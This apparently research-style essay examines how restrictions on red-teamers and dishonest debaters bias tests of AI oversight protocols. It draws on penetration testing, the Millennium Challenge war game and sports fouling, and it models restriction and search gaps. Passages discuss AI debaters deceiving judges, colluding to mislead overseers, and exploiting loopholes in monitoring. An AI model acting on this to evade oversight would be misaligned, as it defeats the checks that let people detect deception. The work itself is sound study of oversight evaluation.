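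This makes the evidence from adaptive attacks on AI defences more relevant to the New York debates than to OpenAI's replay rule. Dishonest debaters in New York may have missed better strategies, and the attacks suggest that such an oversight can be very large. The attacks don't show what would have happened if OpenAI's debaters had been willing to replay forever.

The competitions did restrict attackers, but mainly through software. In the one run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could insert text in only one place, such as the body of a marketing email, and the agent then had a single turn to respond. A real attacker might be able to return and build on a partial success. But participants saw the agent's whole conversation before they wrote anything, which a real attacker usually couldn't.

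Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. Defenders of restraint would approve of excluding such wins, but because the researchers checked after the attacks, they didn't have to rely on anyone to hold back. Debate organisers could sometimes do the same, letting the dishonest side do what it likes and then setting aside wins that depend on a fault in the set-up. This wouldn't work for endless replays, which leave no result to set aside.

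### No team of people is fully optimizing

Defenders of restraint can reply that no test uses a fully optimizing adversary. Even testers who have not been told to hold back get tired, differ in skill and overlook things. If only tests by such an adversary counted as evidence of safety, organisers would have to disregard every test a protocol had ever passed.

Herley's argument about security claims supports this reply. A single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows that it is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. He points out that precautions therefore accumulate, since any new attack, even a speculative one, is a reason to add a precaution, and no observation is ever a reason to drop one. A critic could similarly dismiss any restrained test by imagining that the ban had excluded an attack that would have succeeded.

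Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty. The principled arguments Barnes hoped for would be worth having, but as Herley observes, a proof of security must assume what the attacker can and cannot do. The proof does not cover an attacker who finds a way around those assumptions.

Nasr and colleagues accept that testing can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and they ask evaluators to try as hard as possible to break it. On this view, a test is more informative the harder evaluators try, so 500 people competing for prizes provide better evidence than a list of old attacks, even though none of those people is a fully optimizing adversary.

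The reply is convincing against anyone who insists on a perfect adversary, but it doesn't justify banning a tactic. Evaluators will always have limited abilities, though organisers can reduce this problem by spending more and recruiting better people. A ban is the organisers' own choice, and they often make it knowing that the excluded tactic works. They can narrow their claims to match, as penetration testers do, or lift the ban in some of the trials to measure how much it changes the results, which they can't do for attacks that nobody has thought of.

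## The case for limited claims: what penetration testing does with a restricted scope

Penetration testers don't claim to show everything an unrestricted attacker could do. Suppose a tester spends two weeks attacking a company's website from the internet and fails to get in. The company has some evidence that its website can withstand that kind of attack for about two weeks. It has learned nothing about its office network or whether its staff would give their passwords to a caller.

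In AI oversight, this approach would allow restrained tests but limit what organisers may conclude from them. Organisers could ask dishonest debaters not to use a loophole, provided they disclosed this request wherever they reported the result. Readers would then need to work out how much the restriction could have affected it.

### Agreeing on the limits

The tester and the system's owner set the limits in advance, in a document called the rules of engagement. NIST (2008), the US government's standards institute, describes these as detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, provide a template, in which the two sides write down:

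- which systems the testers may attack, and an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone
- which activities and tools the testers may use
- when the testing will take place, and from where
- what would make the testers stop, and what they should do if they disrupt the network or a real attacker turns up
- any other assumptions and limitations.

The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior managers sign the document to confirm that they understand the boundaries. Testers need specific permission, normally in writing, to depart from it. Most of these limits are therefore instructions rather than technical barriers.

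Many restrictions exist to prevent damage. Testers often attack systems that are in use, and an attack can crash those systems. Organisations may therefore exclude techniques that tend to cause crashes, or confine testing to evenings. Scarfone and colleagues point out that real attackers accept no such limits and can take whatever time they need.

Some restrictions only slightly reduce what the owner learns from a test. Testers can agree to stop once they reach a certain level of access, or when their next step would cause damage. If a tester gains administrator rights on a hospital's database server, the tester doesn't need to delete any records to show the hospital that an attacker could.

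Excluding a whole server or technique loses more information, because nobody finds out whether the attack would have worked. The owner can allow for this only if they know about the exclusion. Scarfone and colleagues put the limitations in the rules of engagement, but their list of contents for an internal report includes only the methods, results, analysis and plan for fixing the problems. A manager who read only the report might never learn that there was an exclude list.

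### Wider tests for European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some banks and other financial firms to undergo a more ambitious exercise called threat-led penetration testing. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). Conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation. Threat-led tests cover a firm's people and procedures as well as its technology, and imitate the attackers most likely to target it. They work roughly like this:

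1. The firm lists its critical functions, such as processing payments, and explains why it has left any of them out of the test. The authority in charge must approve the scope.
2. An outside company researches who might attack the firm and how. The firm chooses at least three scenarios, and the testers turn them into a plan with specific targets, called flags.
3. The testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems don't.
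4. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together and explore issues that the testers couldn't cover.

The testers must still hold back. The regulation forbids them to destroy equipment without authorisation, deliberately interrupt critical functions or add systems to the scope on their own initiative. Their plan must also list the techniques they may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. The European Central Bank's handbook for these tests, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), says that contracts should also rule out blackmail, threats and bribing employees. If a test threatens to cause serious disruption, the head of the control team can suspend it.

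Threat-led testing makes up for some of the restrictions by giving the testers help, known as a "leg-up". Suppose the testers want to reach the payment system through an employee's account, but fail to trick anyone into revealing a password. A criminal might then bribe an employee. The testers aren't allowed to do this, but the control team can give them a login and let them continue from there. The ECB wants firms to record every leg-up. It also expects firms to share only inside information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical limits.

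A leg-up changes what the test measures. For an attack by this route,

chance of reaching the payment system = chance of getting a login × chance of reaching the payment system with a login.

When the firm gives testers a login instead of having them bribe an employee for one, the test provides evidence only about the second factor. If the testers easily reach the payment system, the firm's protection against this attack depends on nobody taking the bribe. If they try hard and still can't reach it, the firm has some evidence that it would be safe even if someone took the bribe.

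When a test can't continue any other way, the testers may work openly with the defenders. In "catch-and-release", the testers resume the attack after the defenders detect them. In "war gaming", the participants work through a more complex scenario to test strategic decisions. Firms can use such exercises to examine steps that would be too dangerous to carry out, although people may make better decisions in an exercise than in a real attack.

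The European rules require fuller reports than the American guide does. Testers must list the flags they reached and missed, the attacks that failed and any leg-ups they received. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also requires them to describe the impact each weakness could have had without the limits of a test. They should say what else they could have exploited with a real attacker's time and resources, and how skilled the attacker would have needed to be. Testers who imitate a hostile state might find, for example, that a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools could have done the same. These are expert guesses about attacks nobody carried out, but readers at least learn what the testers think they missed.

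Less of this information reaches people further from the test. After the test, the authority issues an attestation, which other authorities can use to recognise it. Under the European Commission's rules, the attestation must name the critical functions in scope, any of these that the testers didn't test, and the number of days the attack lasted. It doesn't have to list the banned techniques, which appear in the test plan, so a regulator who saw only the attestation might not know which methods the testers had agreed to avoid. The attestation certifies only that the firm carried out the test properly, and the ECB stresses that no firm passes or fails.

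### Restricted tests of American weapons

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in October 2018 that nearly all the weapon systems the Defense Department had tested during development between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could have compromised their missions. One team of two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

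The testers managed this under considerable restrictions. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with a system. Explicit bans kept one team from attacking a contractor's corporate network that the weapon system relied on, and another from attacking through classified networks. Other limits came from the set-up, as when one team worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the system's outside communications. The testers also tended to imitate attackers of low to moderate skill, and generally didn't target special components such as industrial control systems.

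These restrictions matter mainly when a system withstands the test. GAO gives a suitably limited result for one system, which kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but not insiders or unauthorised people with physical access, such as visitors touring a ship. The people responsible for that system could see which attackers they still had to worry about.

Some officials complained that the tests unrealistically favoured the testers, who had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra help allowed testers to imitate more capable attackers. The same reasoning justifies leg-ups. But an advantage in one part of a test doesn't necessarily make up for a restriction in another. Detailed knowledge of a weapon's design would help a tester find its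 faults, but wouldn't show whether an enemy could get in through the contractor's network.

Even a limited claim can be wrong if an attacker can get in through something the test didn't cover. According to GAO, hackers stole credit card details and other data belonging to 41 million customers of the retailer Target in 2013. They got into the company's network through a subcontractor that handled refrigeration, heating and air conditioning. The payment system had no direct connection to the internet, but it shared a network with another system that the hackers could reach.

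Someone who tested the payment system only from the internet might have found nothing wrong and reported that it was secure. That report would have been false, even though the system was in scope. A safer claim would have been that the tester couldn't reach the payment system directly from the internet. The scope of a test therefore has to include the routes testers tried as well as the systems they attacked.

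Debate organisers face a similar problem if a dishonest debater can use a forbidden tactic to prepare a permitted one. For example, a debater could use a few unnecessary replays to find out how the opponent planned to respond, then choose a false argument based on that. If the organisers banned unnecessary replays, they would test only false arguments made without that preparation, but they might conclude that judges can see through false arguments in general.

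### Millennium Challenge 2002

Restrictions caused a public dispute after Millennium Challenge, a war game that US Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002 to try out new methods of planning and command. The exercise cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. A Blue force representing the United States faced a Red force representing a hostile country in the Persian Gulf region. General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had said beforehand that Red would be free to act as it chose and could win.

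Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red. He expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He also expected Blue to attack, so he struck first with a barrage of missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation, Red quickly sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships.

The controllers restored the fleet and restarted the game. They then told Red to leave air defences where Blue could destroy them and not to shoot down the aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper found that his staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his own, and stepped down as commander partway through. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its report that the organisers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory.

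The organisers had a reasonable case for restarting. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if a force was eliminated on the first day and not restored, the rest of the exercise would be wasted. Real troops were also waiting to practise landings, which they couldn't do if the simulated fleet remained sunk. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, denied that anyone had rigged the result.

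Van Riper objected to the scripting and to claims that the exercise had validated the new methods. He feared that commanders would rely on those methods in a real war even though no opponent had been free to challenge them properly.

Pace's argument justifies the restart, but not the claims that Van Riper criticised. Restoring the fleet was like giving Blue a leg-up, because it let the organisers ask whether Blue's methods would work if its ships survived the first attack. They could have got a useful answer by letting Red fight freely from that point. But they protected the landings from Red's air defences, so a successful landing was weak evidence that the methods would work against a real enemy. The exercise could still show whether Blue's staff could carry out the new procedures, and whether those procedures helped them share information.

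A report with properly limited claims would have presented the first battle as a separate result, then listed the orders that Red received after the restart. By the restart, the organisers already knew how Red could win, so they could choose restrictions that removed the tactics they found most inconvenient, even if they only meant to keep the exercise on schedule.

The OpenAI debate team also changed its rules after dishonest wins, but it was mostly trying to write rules that would restrict AI debaters too, whereas Joint Forces Command's orders to Red would not have restricted a real enemy.

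### Reporting the limits of a debate experiment

Researchers could publish a statement of scope alongside the results of a debate experiment. Readers would then be better off than with AI red-teaming reports that leave out the instructions altogether. The statement could adapt the categories that security testers use:

| What to report | In a security test | In a debate experiment |
|---|---|---|
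| Targets | Systems in scope and the exclude list | Types of question and judge, and the parts of the protocol under test |
| Banned methods | Bribing employees | Endless replays |
| Limits from the set-up | Simulated connections in a laboratory | Character limits and automatic checks on quotations |
| Time | Days of active testing | Length of debates and hours of practice |
| Help for the attacker | A login from the control team | The right to choose the next subject |
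| Attacks left out | Flags the testers didn't reach | Arguments a debater thought of but couldn't use |

The last row is the most useful and the hardest to fill in. A dishonest debater may know of a misleading argument that the organisers have ruled out, and can describe it after the debate, but the description doesn't show how many judges would have believed it. The tester with administrator rights on the hospital's server could stop before deleting anything because the computer would almost certainly have run the next command. A judge, however, might have accepted the argument, noticed the flaw or become suspicious of everything else the debater said.

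Endless replay is an exception, because its effect doesn't depend on the judge. At the point where a debater would have started stalling, they could tell the organisers and then carry on in good faith. The organisers could count how often this happened and still get a verdict from each debate. Debaters might not always know when they would have stalled, but the count would give some idea of how much the results depended on good faith.

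Security testers also face the judge problem when they attack people instead of computers, because they can't know how many employees would give their password to a caller without calling them. When ethics or law rules out an attack on staff, a leg-up lets testers assume the attack worked and examine what would happen next.

Debate organisers could borrow this method. To avoid using a certain kind of manipulation on judges, they could start some debates by telling the judge to accept a false claim that the manipulation might have planted. The honest debater would then try to correct it. If honest debaters usually succeeded, the protocol would have some protection against any tactic that only planted that claim. But a tactic that also made the judge distrust the honest debater could do more damage, and this test wouldn't reproduce that distrust.

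Security testers tend to look for holes that the owner can close, while debate researchers often want to know how accurate judges are across many debates, which they can't learn from one dishonest win. A restriction can change the accuracy figure even if it leaves every kind of attack possible, for instance by making dishonest debaters use their best argument less often. Readers could learn from a statement of scope that the figure may have changed, but not by how much.

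## The case for enforcement: how sport deals with loopholes and with holding back

Penetration testers sign a contract and presumably want to be hired again, so they have good reason to stay within scope. Athletes have less reason to follow a rule when following it would mean losing a match. When football introduced the penalty kick in 1891, one critic called it a "standing insult to sportsmen", because it implied that players would trip and push their opponents on purpose. Imbrišević quotes the complaint in *Robert Simon and the Morality of Strategic Fouling* and adds that deliberate fouls are now common in professional leagues.

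People who take the sporting view of AI oversight would say that a ban belongs to the protocol only if someone detects breaches and the punishment outweighs the gain. They would treat any other ban as a request, which a fully optimizing adversary will ignore.

A well-known example from basketball is deliberately fouling a player who is bad at free throws, which are unhindered shots worth one point each. A fouled player often gets two of them. If the other team grabs him before anyone has a chance to shoot, he will probably miss at least one free throw, and the fouling team then usually gets the ball. Fans call this "Hack-a-Shaq", after Shaquille O'Neal, a dominant player who shot free throws poorly.

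### Whether a deliberate foul is part of the game

Philosophers of sport disagree about what a team is doing when it deliberately fouls a weak shooter. Formalists think the written rules alone make a game what it is. Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the classic formalist text, held that players accept inefficient means just so that the game can take place. A golfer who dropped the ball into the hole by hand wouldn't be playing golf. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2026), Suits wrote that "one cannot (really) play the game unless one obeys the rules". A strict formalist would therefore say the fouling team has stopped playing basketball and so can't win at it.

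This seems too strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) points out, it would also mean that a false start ends a sprint. Formalists reply that some rules define the game, while others say what happens after a breach, but it is often unclear which kind a rule is. A footballer who handles the ball once to stop an attack commits a foul, but if all the players handled it all the time, they would be playing something closer to handball. According to *Suits on Strategic Fouling*, even Suits thought it was sometimes tactically correct to break a rule that carried a fixed penalty.

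Formalism does help explain why obedient evaluators differ from real adversaries. Suits distinguished the physical result players aim for, such as a ball in a hole, from winning, which is possible only within the game. A person playing the dishonest debater wants to win the debate, whereas an AI system trying to get a judge to accept a false answer pursues only the result. Telling such a system that it had stopped playing would make no difference.

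Fred D'Agostino argued in 1981 that a game has an "ethos", a set of unwritten conventions about how to apply its rules. Footballers kick the ball out of play when someone is hurt, though no rule requires it. On this view, deliberately fouling a weak free-throw shooter breaks the rules but may be acceptable if players, coaches and officials generally treat it as part of basketball. NFHS (2026), which writes the rules for American high-school sport, tells referees that fouling to stop the clock is "an accepted coaching and playing strategy", but that they must judge the contact as they would at any other time.

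The usual objection is that a widespread convention can still be bad. A safety test has the further problem that an AI debater may not share the evaluators' conventions. If human debaters avoid a trick because their debating society considers it shabby, the organisers may never learn that it works.

Warren Fraleigh and Robert Simon disagreed about what a contest should measure. Fraleigh (2003) thought it should measure the skills that define the sport, such as dribbling, passing and defending in basketball. Free throws are a "restorative" skill, which players need only because someone broke a rule. A team that deliberately fouls a poor free-throw shooter avoids defending against him, so Fraleigh would reject the tactic.

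Simon (2005) thought that deliberate fouls could be appropriate near the end of a close game. He imagined two evenly matched teams, one of which leads by two points and has the ball with nine seconds left. The leaders can run out the clock unless the trailing team fouls, which would make both teams show that they can perform under pressure. Simon also suggested that free throws might be what a team concedes for a strategic choice, rather than a punishment. But he required that the fouling team have no other reasonable chance of winning, and he doubted that a foul should take away an advantage the other side had already earned. His argument is therefore much weaker for a team that deliberately fouls a poor shooter in the second quarter.

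Imbrišević replies that the leading team has already earned its advantage, and that one side can't change what the contest tests without the other's agreement. Black (2026), in *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, is more sympathetic to strategic fouls but accepts that enough of them turn the contest into a test of managing stoppages. Black suggests that the penalty may then be too weak to protect the sport.

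The distinction between a penalty that permits a tactic and one that deters it also matters for safety tests. If organisers allow a tactic but attach a penalty to it, they should expect the adversary to use it whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. To exclude it, they must make the penalty larger than any benefit the tactic could bring.

### When a foul pays

Suppose a foul gains a team *G*, the referee has a probability *p* of detecting it, and the penalty costs *F*. A team that only wants to win will foul when

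*G* > *p* × *F*.

Say the attacking team scores an average of 1.1 points each time it has the ball, and its weak shooter makes 45% of his free throws. Fouling him prevents an attack worth 1.1 points, so *G* is 1.1. The penalty is two free throws, worth 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 points. The defenders foul openly, so *p* is 1. Each foul saves them an average of 0.2 points, so they should keep fouling.

The defenders want the referee to see the foul, because play stops only when the whistle blows. Adding referees therefore wouldn't help, and the league has to raise *F* instead.

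The NBA did this for part of the game. From the 2016–17 season, it extended a harsher penalty for deliberate fouls away from the ball to the last two minutes of every quarter. The fouled team chooses who takes a single free throw, and then keeps the ball. If an 85% free-throw shooter takes it, the penalty is worth 0.85 + 1.1 = 1.95 points, so the defenders now lose 0.85 points by fouling. The old penalty and the old calculation still apply for the rest of each quarter.

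Detection matters more when players hope to get away with a foul. *Learning to Play Nice* (Ahn, Janssen and colleagues, 2005) models an ice hockey player who can trip an opponent to prevent a likely goal. If nobody notices or retaliates, this improves his team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the referee penalises him, his team loses that gain and, on the model's assumptions, about ten points more. *G* is then 20 and *F* is 30, so he should trip the opponent if the chance of detection is below two-thirds.

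A player who is about to lose may break a rule even when punishment is certain. In the 2010 World Cup quarter-final between Uruguay and Ghana, Luis Suárez used his hands to stop a shot on the goal line in the last moments of extra time. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty kick, which hit the crossbar, and Uruguay won the shoot-out. Without the handball Uruguay would almost certainly have been knocked out, so Suárez had very little to lose by breaking the rule.

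A dishonest debater may be in the same position. Suppose a debater has a 10% chance of winning within the rules, and a 60% chance with a banned trick if the judge misses it. The judge notices the trick 80% of the time and then awards the debate to the other side. The debater still wins 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of debates by cheating, slightly more than by obeying the rules. To deter this debater, the judge would have to detect the trick more than five times out of six, or the penalty would have to be worse than losing. Michael's suggestion that judges vote only for debaters who clearly follow the rules would have this weakness, because the debaters most tempted to cheat expect to lose anyway.

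### What happens when leagues add referees

Leagues can raise the chance of detection by hiring more officials. The NBA added a third referee in 1978, though its commissioner warned that "adding policemen does not, by itself, eliminate crime", according to Sports Illustrated's *Hey, Look, Ma! No Hands* (1978). Economists became interested in such changes because the deterrent effect of police is hard to measure. Cities often hire more police when crime is high, so a simple comparison can make police look ineffective.

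Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison (1984) studied the Atlantic Coast Conference's college basketball tournaments from 1954 to 1983. The conference went from two officials to three in 1979. Referees called an average of 52.2 fouls per game over the whole period, and the third official was associated with a 34% reduction in fouls called. Three officials should notice a larger share of fouls than two, so the drop suggests that players committed fewer.

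The 34% figure proved unreliable. Hutchinson and Yates (2007), in *Crime on the Court*, corrected an error in how the original study coded its data. McCormick and Tollison (2007), in *Crime on the Court, Another Look*, replied that the number of officials still made a difference after the correction. But Kawashima (2012), in *The Effect of Additional Police Force on Crime Rate*, notes that Hutchinson and Yates found no effect when they added later tournaments and used the games' box scores. The original study also compared earlier years with later ones, and basketball may have changed in other ways between them.

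Ice hockey provided a better experiment in the 1998–99 season, when the National Hockey League played 20 of each team's games, chosen essentially at random, with two referees instead of one. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little evidence that players committed fewer offences in those games. But the second referee seemed to have barely changed the chance that an offence was punished, so the experiment was a poor test of whether punishment deters.

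The league used two referees in at least 50 of each team's games the following season. Heckelman and Yates (2003) found that the extra referee increased enforcement in that season but didn't significantly deter players from breaking the rules. One possible reason is that many hockey fouls are impulsive, so the players who commit them aren't calculating *p* × *F*.

These studies are hard to interpret because referees record only the fouls they detect:

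recorded fouls = actual fouls × chance of detection.

Suppose players commit 50 fouls and one referee catches 20 of them, or 40%. With a second referee, players commit 40 fouls and the referees catch 24, or 60%. Recorded fouls rise by a fifth even though players commit a fifth fewer. Economists call the increase in detection the monitoring effect and the decrease in offending the deterrence effect.

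College football introduced an eighth official gradually, and *Criminals on the Field* (Janhuba and Čechová, 2017) compares games with and without one in the 2014 and 2015 seasons. Overall, the extra official led to more recorded penalties, mainly against the offence and in the area the new official watched. But there were signs that the extra official deterred fouls that carry severe punishments. The paper also describes an earlier change in professional football, which moved one official from behind the defence to behind the offence without adding anyone. Penalties against the offence rose by 14% and those against the defence fell by 17%.

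Kawashima's own study of Japanese women's basketball is less convincing. The upper league added a third referee in 2010, but a simple comparison with the lower league showed no significant effect. A second statistical method found one, but its estimate implies that one more referee eliminates over 90% of a player's fouls. Fouls per game in the league never changed by nearly that much.

Deterrence may also take longer than a season or two. Ahn and colleagues found that hockey penalties fell from about 20 minutes per team per game in 1994–95 to about 15 in 2002–03, by which time every game had two referees. Teams seem to have relied less on "goons", players whose job was to hurt opponents who got away with fouls, and goons' salaries fell. Individual players hadn't become better behaved. By then no one-referee games were left for comparison, so something else may have contributed to the drop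 in penalties. But training an AI debater also selects among strategies, and penalties could change which ones remain even if no debater ever weighs the risk of getting caught.

Organisers of safety tests should therefore be careful with counts of rule-breaking. If recorded breaches double after an organiser hires someone to check debate transcripts, the debaters may be breaking the rules less often than before.

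### Repairing the loophole

Sometimes a player exploits a gap in the rules, and the referee has no rule to enforce against it. In an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn, Reddy Mack of Louisville scored and then obstructed Brooklyn's catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules barred only base runners from obstructing fielders, and Mack was no longer a runner once he had scored. The umpire ruled the teammate out anyway. Had he allowed the run, other teams would have copied Mack, and wrestling between players might have become a regular part of the game. The rule-makers later banned the tactic explicitly.

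The badminton tournament at the 2012 London Olympics had a loophole that rewarded players for losing. The women's doubles began with a group stage, and each pair's position in its group decided whom it would face in the knockout rounds. After one strong Chinese pair unexpectedly finished second in its group, China's top pair could avoid that pair until the final by losing its last group match. Both pairs in that match had already qualified, and the South Korean opponents didn't want to win either. The players repeatedly served into the net or hit the shuttlecock out, and the longest rally in one game lasted four shots. Later that evening, another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair also tried to lose.

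The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for not using their best efforts to win. For the next Olympics, it added a second draw after the group stage for pairs that finished second, so a pair that lost on purpose would no longer know whom it would face.

The players had held back because the format gave them a reason to. The federation could punish them easily because they made it so obvious. A pair that lost a few close rallies on purpose would have been much harder to catch, so the new draw was probably better protection than the threat of disqualification. Organisers of a safety test have the same difficulty if an evaluator quietly stops trying, since a weak argument may be the best the evaluator could find.

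Ultimate, a team sport played with a flying disc, relies on good faith, as did the replay rule in OpenAI's debates. Players call their own fouls, even at world championships. If the other side disputes a call, the disc usually goes back to the thrower, who tries again. The international rules contain no harsh penalties because players are trusted not to cheat intentionally, and teams rate each other's conduct after each match. This seems to work among players who value their reputation and expect to meet again. It would give little protection against an opponent who cared only about the score, and the main American professional league uses referees.

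### Who has to obey the rule

Sporting bodies can enforce their bans on the same players in the real contest, an advantage that organisers of safety tests usually lack. If the NBA tries out a penalty in pre-season games and players stop deliberately fouling weak free-throw shooters, it can keep the penalty for the championship. The tactic is then unavailable to every team, so a team loses nothing by preparing without it.

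A ban in a safety test can carry over in this way if the finished protocol enforces it too, as it could by using the New York debates' software check on quotations. Threatening to withhold a bonus may make human debaters obey a ban perfectly, but an AI debater would have no bonus to lose, so the organisers would need a different penalty that affected its training or its chance of winning.

Organisers may be unable to penalise attackers from outside. A company can dismiss a red-teamer who breaks the rules by bribing its staff, but not a criminal who does the same.

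## How far, and in which direction, restraint shifts the result

If organisers can't force a real adversary to obey a ban they set for evaluators, they need to know how much the ban changed their results. The ban often makes a protocol look safer than it is, and the restrained test can't measure by how much. But a ban can also help evaluators find faults they would otherwise miss.

### Two gaps

Let *S* be the set of all strategies open to an adversary facing the finished protocol, and let *R* be the set of permitted strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, so "use the trick on physics questions and argue normally on the rest" counts as one. Each strategy *s* has a chance *w*(*s*) of getting the judge to accept the wrong answer. *W*(*S*) is the highest success rate in *S*, which a fully optimizing adversary would achieve, and *W*(*R*) is the highest in *R*.

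Every permitted strategy also belongs to *S*, and removing options from a list can't raise its maximum, so

*W*(*R*) ≤ *W*(*S*).

Evaluators may not find the best permitted strategy. If the best one they find succeeds at a rate *F*, the test falls short of the true danger by

*W*(*S*) − *F* = [*W*(*S*) − *W*(*R*)] + [*W*(*R*) − *F*].

The restriction gap is *W*(*S*) − *W*(*R*), and the search gap is *W*(*R*) − *F*. Suppose a banned trick wins 60% of debates, the best permitted strategy wins 10%, and the best strategy the evaluators found wins 4%. The restriction gap is then 50 percentage points and the search gap is 6, for a total shortfall of 56. Better evaluators with more time could close only the search gap.

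The New York debates had no ban on human debaters, so their restriction gap was probably close to zero. OpenAI's replay rule is harder to classify because the gap is enormous if *S* describes the human game but zero if *S* describes the AI version, which has no replays.

Organisers also have to decide what counts as a win. Michael and colleagues note that on some questions, the best play by both debaters might end in a stalemate because the arguments are too complex for the judge. Banning stalling tactics may create a large restriction gap if a stalemate counts as a failure of the protocol, but it may make no difference if only wrong verdicts count.

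A test can leave out some strategies even though nobody banned them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes in its model of debate that the two debaters compete, but warns that advanced AI systems might instead collude to deceive the judge. A dishonest human debater can't collude with an opponent who is sincerely honest.

### Why wins carry over and failures don't

An unrestrained adversary can copy any strategy that wins for a restrained evaluator, so *W*(*S*) is at least that strategy's success rate. A restrained evaluator's failure does not put an upper limit on *W*(*S*).

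The same asymmetry appears in the standard Barnes and colleagues set for debate. They wanted the judge to prefer honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, so that honesty would be the best way to play. If even one permitted dishonest strategy beat honesty more than half the time, the protocol would fail that standard. But if evaluators tried every permitted strategy and none succeeded, they still wouldn't know whether the protocol met the standard, because it also covers the strategies they were banned from trying.

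AI red-teaming has the same limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't tell testers to look for.

The rule that wins carry over has exceptions, because it assumes that a strategy's success rate is fixed. The rate depends on how the judge and the honest debater behave, and a ban can change their behaviour. For example, if the judge knows that debaters are forbidden to invent expert credentials, the judge may stop checking what they say about experts. A dishonest debater may then win by quoting a real expert out of context, which a more suspicious judge might have caught.

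An experiment with professional hackers suggests that suspicion doesn't always help. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed attacks on a simulated network, some versions of which contained decoys that looked like real computers but couldn't be broken into. Among the hackers who faced decoys, those who had read a warning about possible deception aimed one common attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who hadn't. They also set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Similarly, a judge watching for a forbidden trick might become worse at noticing permitted ones, and the restrained test would then understate how well the permitted tricks work.

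A win under restraint may also depend on the opponent's good faith. For example, under the replay rule, a dishonest debater might change the meaning of a word late in a debate, and the honest debater might let it pass because they have already asked for two replays and don't want to seem to be stalling. The dishonest debater would then win only because the opponent held back. In the AI version, the honest debater could have questioned a saved copy without delaying anyone.

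The rule can also fail if the organisers gave the evaluator help that a real adversary wouldn't have, such as the login a bank gives its penetration testers, because the winning strategy may then not belong to *S*. In all these cases the organisers can repeat the winning argument without the help, and with a judge and an honest debater who don't expect or show restraint.

### How restraint can reverse a ranking

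Researchers often test protocols to decide which one to use. They might hope that a ban, even if it makes every protocol look safer, will at least leave the protocols in the right order. It may not. Consider two protocols with these illustrative failure rates:

| Protocol | Against the best permitted strategy | Against the loophole |
|---|---:|---:|
| P | 10% | 60% |
| Q | 20% | 25% |

P fails half as often as Q in a restrained test but more than twice as often against an adversary who uses the loophole.

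The better choice depends on how likely the loophole is to remain open when the protocol is in use. Call this chance *q*, and assume for now that it is the same for both protocols and that the adversary uses the loophole whenever it is open. The expected failure rates are then

P: 10% × (1 − *q*) + 60% × *q* = 10% + 50% × *q*

Q: 20% × (1 − *q*) + 25% × *q* = 20% + 5% × *q*.

P is preferable only if 45% × *q* is less than 10%, so *q* must be below about 22%. If the organisers think they have a two-in-three chance of closing the loophole, they should still choose Q.

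The break-even chance is the difference between the protocols' restrained failure rates (here 10 points) divided by the difference between their restriction gaps (here 45 points). A restrained test can estimate the first difference but not the second, so the organisers need other evidence about the loophole, even if only from a few trials in which evaluators may use it.

The loophole may also be easier to close in one protocol than in the other. If Q's loophole is certain to stay open, P is preferable as long as its own has less than a 30% chance of staying open, and that threshold falls to 20% if Q's is certain to be closed. These calculations use average failure rates, so an overseer who could not survive even one period with a 60% failure rate might reject P at a much lower value of *q*.

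*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives an example in which a model's good behaviour, rather than a ban, produces a misleading ranking. In a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, an AI system picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it, which is the same as having no oversight. Because current models usually tell the truth, OpenTrust would still make a weak judge more accurate than a serious protocol would. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

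One proposed measure is how much the AI system gains by being truthful. The judge assigns a probability to the system's answer, and the gain is the logarithm of that probability when the system argues for the truth, minus the logarithm when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives a truthful system 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the gain is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the judge gives both a probability of 1, so the gain is zero and the system has no incentive to be honest.

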